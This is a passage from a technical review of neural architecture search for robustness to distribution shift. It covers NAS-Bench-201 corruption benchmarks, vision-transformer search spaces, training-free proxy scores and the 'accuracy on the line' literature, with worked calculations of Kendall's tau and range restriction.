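A search usually returns one network. If that network does well in fog, the score may have ranked good designs highly, or the search may have been lucky. Testing a handful of networks, such as the five in each FlatNAS comparison, hardly helps, because a good tau can easily arise by chance. For 1,000 networks ranked at random, tau would have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so even a tau of 0.3 would clearly not be due to chance.

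Testing every candidate also produces a table of results that other researchers can reuse. They can compute a new score for each design and compare it with the recorded accuracies, or rerun a search a hundred times by looking up results instead of training networks. Most search spaces are too large to test in full, but a random sample of 1,000 designs gives nearly the same tau as the whole space.

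A random sample contains mostly ordinary designs, but a search is supposed to find exceptional ones, and a high tau doesn't guarantee that the best designs are ranked correctly.

### 6,466 small networks on corrupted images

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201 on each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The benchmark lists 15,625 designs, but many describe the same network, because one of the five operations passes the data on unchanged and another drops the connection. The benchmark's creators had already trained every distinct design with the same recipe, using only flips and crops to vary the training images, so none of the networks had been trained on added blur or noise.

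The best design averages 58.55% accuracy over all corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, about 36 points below the best clean accuracy of 94.68%. For most corruptions, the gap between the average design and the best one grows with severity, so architecture seems to matter more when the corruption is worse.

A design that does well on one corruption is often unremarkable on another. Jung and colleagues describe the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy on the different corruptions as mostly uncorrelated at medium severity on CIFAR-10-C. This makes it hard for a single score to predict robustness to every corruption. If the 15 corruption rankings were completely uncorrelated, the squared correlations between any one score and those rankings could add up to at most 1, so a score that did equally well on all of them would have a correlation of at most 0.26 with each. The real rankings are presumably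 less independent, since several of the corruptions are kinds of noise or blur, but the limit shows why a score might work for one corruption and fail for another. The 15 corruptions include fog and image compression, both of which concern the roadside designer.

Average accuracy over all corruptions is easier to predict. It rises fairly steadily with clean accuracy, and designs with more filter weights tend to do better on both. Averaging probably helps because the peculiarities of individual corruptions partly cancel. The space also contains some designs that do very badly on any images, including cells with no filters.

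Size does not fully explain robustness. The design with the best average accuracy on corrupted images differs from the design with the best clean accuracy in only two of six operations. It drops one 3×3 filter and replaces a 1×1 filter with a 3×3 one, so each cell has almost the same number of filter weights. Changing any single operation in the best clean design lowers both its clean and its corrupted accuracy, so a search that changed one operation at a time would get stuck there, even if it could measure corrupted accuracy directly.

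Jung and colleagues also looked at the 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 filters and no 1×1 filters, which all have the same number of parameters. The 20 most robust designs mostly place the two filters one after the other, and almost none has a filter on the connection directly from the cell's input to its output. This holds for both corruptions and adversarial attacks. Jung and colleagues present the idea that stacking filters improves robustness as a hypothesis, which would be easy to test in another search space.

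Each design contributes one trained network per dataset, so the rankings depend partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained with different random seeds can perform very differently on a single severe corruption, so some of the disagreement between corruptions may come from the choice of seed. Averages over all 75 corrupted versions should be more reliable.

### Choosing by clean accuracy or by attack accuracy

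Jung and colleagues ran four search methods on their table, each looking up at most 300 designs. One set of searches maximised clean accuracy, and the other maximised accuracy under FGSM, an adversarial attack that shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. No search used accuracy on common corruptions. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Search method | Clean, chosen by clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, chosen by clean accuracy | Clean, chosen by attack accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, chosen by attack accuracy |
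|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 94.65% | 56.90% | 93.86% | 56.57% |
| Evolution | 94.53% | 56.21% | 93.77% | 56.11% |
| Random search | 94.22% | 55.60% | 93.57% | 55.10% |
| BANANAS | 94.21% | 55.52% | 93.52% | 54.88% |
| Best in the space | 94.68% | 58.55% | 94.68% | 58.55% |

Searching by attack accuracy raised accuracy under FGSM by 2 to 5.5 points. But with every method, it gave slightly lower accuracy on common corruptions than searching by clean accuracy did. So although a designer could compute attack accuracy from her own photographs, it is a poor stand-in for corruption accuracy in this space.

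Selecting designs by clean accuracy works better than the weak correlations for single corruptions might suggest. Local search nearly always finds the design with the highest clean accuracy or one almost as good, and its choices average 56.90% on corrupted images, 1.65 points below the best in the space. The four methods rank in the same order on clean and corrupted images. Local search beats random search by 0.43 points on clean images and 1.30 points on corrupted ones. A better proxy score could improve on local search by at most 1.65 points on average across corruptions, though it might gain more on a particular corruption.

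### The Jacobian and Hessian scores

A Jacobian score measures how strongly a network's outputs react to small changes in its input. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that contains the rate of change of every output with respect to every pixel. For a small change $d$ to the image $x$, the outputs $f$ change by

$$f(x+d) - f(x) \approx J d.$$

The score is the Frobenius norm of this matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

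$$|J|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{c,i} J_{c,i}^2}.$$

A network with a lower norm should be more robust. If $d$ is independent noise with standard deviation $s$ on every pixel, the average squared change in the outputs is $s^2|J|_F^2$. With a norm of 4 and noise of 0.05, the outputs typically change by 0.2.

Whether a move of 0.2 changes the network's prediction depends on how far apart the outputs are. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles both the norm and the gaps between outputs without changing any prediction. The score therefore has the same scale problem as fixed-size weight noise.

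The Hessian score measures the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply. Near a minimum, a step of length $t$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\lambda t^2/2$. With $\lambda = 200$, a step of 0.1 adds about 1 to the loss. FlatNAS uses random noise, which averages over many directions instead of measuring only the sharpest.

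Jung and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which curvature they measured. They define the Hessian with respect to the input image but cite a tool for analysing the loss surface during training, which is normally a function of the weights. If they measured curvature in the weights, their score is closely related to the flatness scores in GeNAS and FlatNAS.

Jung and colleagues computed both scores for every design, once with random initial weights, which requires no training, and once with trained weights. Both scores agreed well with the ranking under weak attacks but not under stronger ones. They also compared the scores with the rankings on corrupted images, but drew conclusions only about attacks. The evidence on corruptions comes from a later study of transformers, in which the Jacobian score did badly.

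### 3,000 vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, whose length is the embedding dimension. In every layer, several attention heads exchange information between patches, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each patch separately. A designer can vary the embedding dimension, the number of layers, the number of heads and the width of the MLP.

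Ho and colleagues built a benchmark called OoD-ViT-NAS from an earlier search method's three search spaces, named Tiny, Small and Base in order of increasing size. They drew 1,000 random designs from each space and tested them on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and four other datasets. Of these four, ImageNet-P contains milder disturbances than ImageNet-C, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs restyled to look like artworks. ImageNet-D's creators used an image generator and kept only the images that were hard for classifiers. ImageNet-O tests whether a network can detect unfamiliar examples, so its results are not ordinary accuracies.

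The range below is the difference between the best and the worst of the 1,000 designs.

| Search space | Range of ID accuracy | Average range on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.06 points | 3.81 points |
| Small | 2.25 points | 4.86 points |
| Base | 0.56 points | 2.74 points |

Ho and colleagues report average accuracy ranges of 1.39 points on ID data and 3.80 points on shifted data, although the three ID ranges they list average 1.29. The widest range on any shift is 11.85 points. As in NAS-Bench-201, the range grows as corruptions become more severe.

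Ho and colleagues compare these ranges with a recent training method that improved accuracy under shift by 1.9 points, and conclude that choosing an architecture can help as much or more. This overstates the benefit of choosing an architecture, because the 1.9 points are a gain over an ordinary baseline, while the range is the distance from the worst design to the best. A designer who would otherwise have picked an average design could gain only part of that range, even with a score that always identified the best design. Both figures are also small compared with the accuracy lost under shift. One of the paper's example networks correctly classifies 81.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 33.0% of sketches and 13.6% of ImageNet-A.

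ID accuracy was an imperfect guide to accuracy on shifted data, though the narrow range of ID accuracy tends to weaken the correlation. The correlation was strongest on ImageNet-P, which differs least from ordinary photographs. Ho and colleagues also divided the Small designs into 30 size bands and took the design with the highest ID accuracy in each. These designs were generally not the best of their size under shift, which is unsurprising because a match requires both rankings to agree on first place. The possible loss is also limited, because no choice within the Small space can lose more than the range of accuracy on that shift, which averages 4.86 points.

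### How CRoZe compares two copies of a network

Most training-free scores are designed to predict ID accuracy. *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) introduced CRoZe, a score designed to predict robustness to both attacks and corruptions. It makes a perturbed copy of an untrained network, then feeds clean images to the original and perturbed versions of the same images to the copy.

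CRoZe measures how similar the two copies are in their internal features, their training gradients, and their weights after a single training step. A design gets a high score if all three stay close. The idea is that such a network would learn much the same thing from damaged images as from clean ones.

CRoZe alters the training images, so it meets the restriction to in-distribution data only on the looser reading. It also extrapolates from a network's behaviour during its first training step to its behaviour after training, and the two may be only weakly related.

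### Training-free scores against parameter count

Ho and colleagues compared nine scores with ID accuracy and with results on the eight shifted sets. One score counts parameters and another counts FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to process an image. DSS and AutoProx-A are designed for vision transformers. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if individual weights were removed. The table gives Kendall's tau averaged over the three search spaces, first for ID accuracy, then for all eight shifted sets together, then for three of those sets separately.

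| Score | ID accuracy | All shifted sets | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.59 | -0.08 |
| FLOPs | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.60 | -0.08 |
| DSS | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.59 | -0.07 |
| AutoProx-A | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 | -0.07 |
| CRoZe | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | -0.08 |
| SNIP | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.46 | -0.09 |
| GraSP | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | -0.03 |
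| MeCo | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| Jacobian | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | -0.01 |

Parameter count has the highest average tau on shifted data, 0.36, which means it orders 68% of candidate pairs correctly. DSS orders 67% correctly, and the Jacobian score 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. How many points of accuracy a better ordering gains depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy.

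CRoZe's focus on robustness has no visible benefit here. It performs almost the same as SNIP, a score borrowed from work on removing unneeded weights, and the two have the same tau to two decimal places on ImageNet-C. CRoZe was developed for convolutional networks, so it may do better on those.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the scores become much less effective on shifted data. Their overall averages do drop, but two datasets cause most of that drop. The scores fail on the generated images in ImageNet-D and do poorly on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. On the other six sets, they are about as mediocre as they are on ID data. Tau averages 0.45 over those six sets for parameter count, almost the same as for ID accuracy, and 0.43 for DSS, slightly higher than for ID accuracy.

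Every score has a slightly negative tau on ImageNet-D, which Ho and colleagues attribute to the set's distorted objects and unrealistic backgrounds. The set's small size may also contribute. Its 4,800 images are divided among changes of background, texture and material, so if the three groups are equally large, one percentage point within a group corresponds to about 16 images. Some of the differences between designs are probably noise, which no score could predict.

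The averages over search spaces also hide large differences. ID accuracy is measured on only one test set, so the standard deviation of 0.33 that Ho and colleagues give for parameter count must come from differences among the three spaces. With an average of 0.46 and that much spread, tau must be below 0.3 in at least one of them. A designer who chose parameter count for its average could easily be working in a space where it does much worse. White and colleagues give a similar warning about training-free scores in general, which earlier work found unreliable in larger search spaces.

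### Embedding dimension and the two peaks

Of the features Ho and colleagues varied, embedding dimension was most strongly related to accuracy on shifted data. Overall, tau was 0.19 for the number of layers, 0.09 for MLP width and 0.07 for the number of heads. When they held those three roughly constant in the Small space, tau for embedding dimension was 0.65.

This also explains why the distribution of accuracy on shifted data has two peaks in the Small space. Designs with an embedding dimension of 320 mostly fall in the lower peak, and designs with 384 or 448 mostly fall in the higher one.

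Two peaks can make a score look more useful than it is. Suppose a third of the designs belong to the lower peak and the rest to the higher one, with no overlap, and a score separates the two groups but orders designs at random within each. It correctly orders every pair from different groups, and those make up 44% of all pairs. Correct and incorrect orderings cancel out among the remaining pairs, so tau is 0.44. Yet the score doesn't help the roadside designer, who would consider only designs in the higher group.

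Parameter count may work in much the same way. In a vision transformer, the number of MLP weights grows with the square of the embedding dimension, so increasing the dimension from 320 to 448 nearly doubles it, while going from 12 layers to 14 adds only 17%. In the Small space, parameter count therefore mostly reflects the embedding dimension. Calculating tau separately for each embedding dimension would show whether any of the nine scores adds information beyond that.

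Ho and colleagues also checked the finding outside their benchmark by changing one feature at a time in a standard transformer, ViT-B-32. They trained each version on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested it on the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R.

| Version | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5M | 41.58% |
| Embedding dimension 840 instead of 768 | 98.6M | 48.28% |
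| 128 heads instead of 12 | 87.5M | 43.47% |
| 16 layers instead of 12 | 115.9M | 37.80% |
| Wider MLPs | 101.7M | 42.61% |

Widening the embedding improved the network by 6.7 points, while adding layers made it worse. The wider version also beat ViT-L-32, a standard design that has three times as many parameters and reached 44.33%. Parameter count would have been a poor predictor of performance in this experiment, since the version with extra layers has more parameters than the one with the wider embedding.

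A gain of 6.7 points from a 9% wider embedding is surprisingly large, and the comparison has only one result per version and no ID accuracies. The wider network may simply have trained better on this small dataset and improved on ordinary photographs too. Repeating the test with several seeds and reporting ID accuracy would show whether it did.

Ho and colleagues propose an explanation, that wider embeddings help a network learn fine detail. They filtered test images to keep mainly the fine detail and found that designs with wider embeddings classified them better. But those designs also do better on unfiltered images, so the result doesn't show that fine detail is the reason.

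### The effect of inherited weights

Each of the 3,000 transformers inherits its weights from one of three supernets instead of being trained separately, which made the study feasible. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which inherited weights performed as well as separately trained ones, or better, but nobody has checked whether the designs in OoD-ViT-NAS would rank in the same order on shifted data if each were trained separately.

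Sharing weights may make designs more alike than separate training would, which would narrow the ranges. It may also widen them by penalising some designs more than others. If using part of a wide network's weights harms narrow networks most, the advantage of a large embedding dimension is partly an effect of the supernet. The ViT-B-32 experiment is some evidence against this, because it trained each version separately.

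The designs in a space also share one random seed. If the Small supernet learned a feature that fails on sketches, many of its designs would share the weakness. Training a second supernet with another seed and comparing the two rankings would show how much the seed affects the ranking, and would take far less compute than training 1,000 networks separately.

The NAS-Bench-201 study doesn't have this problem, because each design's weights were trained separately. But it covers only tiny images and one family of small convolutional networks, and its best designs are far less accurate than modern classifiers. Since the two studies have opposite strengths, it is somewhat reassuring that larger networks tend to be more robust to corruptions in both.

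### Combining scores

Weak scores can be more useful together. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a design's accuracy from 15 scores. They used 80% of the 6,466 designs in NAS-Bench-201 for training and the rest for testing. They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give a negative value.

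| Accuracy to predict, CIFAR-10 | Most important score alone | All 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| FGSM attack | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| PGD attack | -0.31 | 0.65 |
| APGD attack | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Square attack | 0.16 | 0.75 |

PGD and APGD repeat an attack like FGSM in many small steps, and Square searches for damaging changes at random. One score is almost enough to predict clean accuracy, but predicting accuracy under attack takes several. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important score, the predictions got only slightly worse, and sometimes no worse. The results for one score alone probably understate how well it predicts accuracy, because a random forest with default settings easily fits noise when it has only one input.

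The combination isn't training-free in the ordinary sense. The forest learned from more than 5,000 designs whose accuracy under attack was already known, so a designer would first have to train and attack many networks. She could do that with her summer photographs alone, since attacks need no new images, but for fog she would have to simulate it.

Lukasik and colleagues predicted only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, although the dataset they used also records accuracy on the 15 corruptions. Fitting the same random forest to the corruption accuracies would take very little computation and would show whether a combination of scores can predict robustness to corruptions.

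### Scores proposed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers keep proposing new training-free scores, but three recent examples all measure success by ID accuracy.

*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores an untrained network by how similar its internal responses to different images are. Lower similarity gives a higher score, and later layers count for more. The method aims to beat parameter count and FLOPs consistently, which existing scores fail to do, a weakness Ho and colleagues also found. Its benchmarks use ordinary test images.

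A score from June 2026 ignores the designer's data completely. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, feed random noise with random labels into an untrained network. They multiply a measure of how well gradients spread through it by a measure of how many independent directions its activations use. For one layer whose activations have variances $\lambda_i$ along their principal directions, the effective number of directions is

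$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal variances give 4, while one large variance and three zeros give 1. Apart from random variation, a design gets the same score whatever the photographs show. The score could still favour designs that are robust in general, but Zhou and colleagues compare it only with ID accuracy in their experiments.

*ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) combines existing scores. It starts with 13 and leaves out those that largely duplicate others. For example, parameter count and FLOPs have a correlation of 0.996 in NAS-Bench-201. A surrogate model then learns from the remaining scores and the layout of each design, and chooses which designs to train next. With a budget of 200 trained networks, the method found on average 52.3% of the 100 most accurate designs for CIFAR-10 and 65.8% for CIFAR-100.

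Counting how many of the 100 best designs a method finds is closer to what a designer needs than calculating tau over the whole space. With Jung and colleagues' records, one could do the same count for the 100 designs that perform best in fog. Touayouch and colleagues use in-distribution accuracy both to guide the search and to judge it.

### The missing test of weight noise

FlatNAS's robustness measure $R$ is not among the nine scores that Ho and colleagues tested, and Jung and colleagues published their study a year before FlatNAS appeared.

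Trained weights are available for all 6,466 designs in NAS-Bench-201, along with their accuracy on every corruption, so a proper test would require no new training. Someone could add 5% noise to each network's weights, measure how much its training error rises, and compare that rise with the recorded accuracies. For a good result, the rise would have to predict accuracy on corrupted data better than clean accuracy and parameter count do, both across the whole space and among the few hundred most accurate designs. A poor result would not be conclusive for FlatNAS itself, because FlatNAS first trains its candidates with a variant of SAM, whereas these networks had ordinary training.

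## How well in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy across trained models

Across large and varied collections of trained networks, ID accuracy often predicts accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. This is the best argument for choosing an architecture by ID accuracy alone. The relation can be weak among networks of similar accuracy, which may explain why ID accuracy ranks architectures poorly within NAS-Bench-201 and OoD-ViT-NAS. On some datasets, however, the relation is missing or reversed, and a narrow range of accuracies cannot explain a reversal.

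### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data from the training distribution and from shifted distributions. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks, and differed in random seed, training algorithm and amount of training data. For each shift, Miller and colleagues plotted every model's shifted accuracy against its ID accuracy.

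They put both axes on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where improvements are hard to get. Going from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models often lie close to a straight line:

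$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{OOD}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) + b.$$

This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. The table gives the R² of each fitted line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
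| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian pixel noise | 0.44 | not given |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The fog result is encouraging for the designer of the roadside camera. However, moving her camera to a new site is more like switching between the wildlife cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and background. In-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy much less closely there.

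Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the choice of neural architecture may not affect the gap between ID and shifted accuracy either. If every design lay exactly on a rising line, no proxy score could pick a better design than ID accuracy does, because the most accurate design on the pilot photographs would also be the most accurate in fog.

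The designer can't check whether such a line exists for her own shift. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that even when one exists, it helps to choose between models but doesn't give their shifted accuracy without labelled shifted data, which she would need to find $a$ and $b$.

### Why lines form, and why pixel noise breaks them

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. Two classes have their centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an ID accuracy whose probit is $\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma|\theta|)$. Now let a shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and move the centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new probit is

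$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{|\theta|}.$$

With $d$ input dimensions, the last factor is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one when $d$ is large. All classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, so it fails if the shift changes a feature that some classifiers rely on, such as the angle of the light.

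The model also explains the poor fit for pixel noise. Suppose classifier A uses a coarse feature with a signal of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while classifier B uses a fine feature with a signal of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a probit of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers A's accuracy to 96.3% and B's to 65.3%. Noise that enlarged both standard deviations by the same factor would have lowered their accuracy equally. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the added noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

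FlatNAS seems to have gained most on images with pixel noise, which is also where adding another score to ID accuracy could improve predictions most. Another score may help less on larger images, because the relationship between ID accuracy and corrupted accuracy was closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption.

The relation was even weaker on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled by whether they contain tumour. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds do not fully explain it.

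### Effective robustness

A network that does well in fog may simply be a better network. To separate the two, Miller and colleagues recommend a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, called effective robustness, which is the amount by which a network beats the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$acc_{OOD} - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{ID}) + b\right).$$

For example, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$, the line predicts 83.7% accuracy in fog for a network with 95% ID accuracy. If the network's actual accuracy in fog is 86%, its effective robustness is 2.3 percentage points.

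The GeNAS network's gain on ImageNet-V2 probably reflects no effective robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best FlatNAS network was more accurate on corrupted images than the retrained CNAS network, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. It therefore has more effective robustness than the CNAS network, as long as the line that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy slopes upward.

However, effective robustness would be a bad target for a search. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a good classifier with random guessing produces models above the line. If the 95% network in the example guessed randomly among ten classes half the time, its accuracy would fall to 52.5% on ID data and 48% in fog. The line predicts only 32.9% in fog at that ID accuracy, so the network would have an effective robustness of about 15 points, even though guessing made it less accurate on both kinds of data.

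### 172 pairs of datasets

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) tested whether the line is typical. The researchers fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, producing over 31,000 networks. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and the other for the shifted test.

Wenzel and colleagues found that shifted accuracy clearly rose with in-distribution (ID) accuracy in only some pairs of ID and shifted datasets. In others, nearly all networks had the same high ID accuracy but differed widely in shifted accuracy. Some shifts were so severe that every network failed, and the remaining pairs showed no clear relation. The researchers never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they still recommend maximising ID accuracy.

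They also compared ID error with other measurements a designer could make without shifted data, including calibration (whether a network's confidence matches how often it is right), resistance to attacks, and error on artificially corrupted images. Of these, ID error best predicted error under natural shifts, and combining it with the others improved the prediction only a little. Accuracy on another shifted dataset was a better predictor and added information that ID error lacked. This supports collecting a few labelled photographs from a second site rather than computing a more elaborate score on photographs from the first.

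When networks tied on ID accuracy, their ranking on shifted data seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. If some architectures were robust in general, the same ones should have ranked highest each time. This is evidence against a single design being robust to everything, but it is limited because there were only nine architectures, which also differed in their pretraining.

### Inverse relations

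Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues had not found. They started with ten DenseNet-121 models that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each model and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For almost all of the ten original models, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

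The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues widened it by training 24 last layers at a time with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features in the same way. This forced the layers to use different features. In these models, shifted accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then fell.

The choice of models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten epochs of retraining and plotted all ten copies together, the falling trends were no longer visible, and the points formed a vertical band like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' results. They make a similar criticism of a later study that reported no correlation, in which every model was tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98 to 99%.

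Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength between in-distribution and shifted accuracy on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, whose creators broke the link between birds and backgrounds in the test images. Inverse relations also appeared without such a design, for example when networks classified research abstracts from a different period by subject. On a set of yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, and only the most accurate models showed a small trade-off. Even a small trade-off among the most accurate models matters, because an architecture search chooses from those models.

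These experiments are only indirect evidence about architecture search, because they vary the number of epochs, the seed and the training method, mostly with a fixed architecture. They show that stopping training at the highest ID accuracy can reduce shifted accuracy, but they don't show that more accurate architectures are less robust.

Noisy labels can also cause a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the combination of noisy labels and nuisance features, which are details of the input unrelated to its class. If someone labelled a few cars as lorries, a network can fit those photographs only by memorising something incidental, such as litter on the verge. This does little harm at a clean pilot site, but it could cause many errors at a site with litter everywhere.

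### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, the strong positive relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy disappears. The main condition, given in the same group's earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the shifted data. Most leading test sets still show the strong relation, so good results on them are weak evidence about whether a model relies on spurious features.

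The criticism matters to a designer worried about the lorry timetable, but it doesn't make the fog result less relevant to a designer who expects fog.

A second 2025 paper shows that shifted accuracy can rise with in-distribution accuracy over a whole test set even when it falls on part of that set. Suppose three quarters of the photographs from a new site show daylight and a quarter show dusk. A network with lower in-distribution accuracy might classify 60% of each group correctly, while one with higher in-distribution accuracy classifies 90% of the daylight photographs and 40% of the dusk photographs correctly. Accuracy over all the photographs would then be 60% for the first network and 77.5% for the second.

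Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such hidden groups without knowing in advance what they might have in common. Their method, OODSelect, gives each shifted image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$corr(acc_{ID}, acc_{OOD}^{s}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $acc_{OOD}^{s}$ is accuracy on the weighted images, $S$ is the desired number of images and $\lambda$ sets how strictly the method enforces it. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, chose the images using some of the models, and measured the correlation on others.

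On photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, the correlation between models' in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all images but -0.77 over a selected subset of 1,000, about a sixth of the set. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 over all images but -0.60 over a subset containing 77% of them. In PACS, the largest subset with a correlation of -0.3 or lower contained only 6% of the images.

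The correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. The reversal persisted but was weaker when the selection and test models came from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This suggests that the families rely on partly different spurious features. If so, the choice of architecture could matter on the selected images.

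A negative correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, and searching for reversals tends to find the most extreme ones. For the X-rays, accuracy on the 77% probably fell only slightly as ID accuracy rose. If it had fallen steeply, the other 23% could hardly have produced such a strong positive relation overall. The hidden groups matter most if the network will be used mainly on similar images, as at a site where most lorries pass at dusk.

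### How a strong line can give a weak ranking

Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, whereas an architecture search chooses among designs of nearly equal quality. This narrower range lowers the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy even if nothing else changes, an effect called range restriction.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probits of ID and shifted accuracy, with $y = ax + b + e$, where $e$ is scatter around the line. If $x$ has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation $r$ satisfies

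$$r^2 = \frac{a^2\sigma_x^2}{a^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Now keep only networks whose ID accuracies are closer together, so that the standard deviation of $x$ shrinks to $u\sigma_x$ while the scatter stays the same. Substituting this into the equation gives the new correlation:

$$r_u = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $u = 0.2$, this is $0.19/\sqrt{0.0975 + 0.0361}$, or about 0.52. The next table also gives the share of model pairs that ID accuracy ranks correctly. Assuming both accuracies are normally distributed on the probit scale, this share is $1/2 + \arcsin(r_u)/\pi$.

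| Spread of ID accuracy | Correlation, from r = 0.95 | Pairs in order | Correlation, from R² = 0.99 | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 90% | 0.99 | 97% |
| One half | 0.84 | 81% | 0.98 | 94% |
| One fifth | 0.52 | 67% | 0.89 | 85% |
| One tenth | 0.29 | 59% | 0.71 | 75% |

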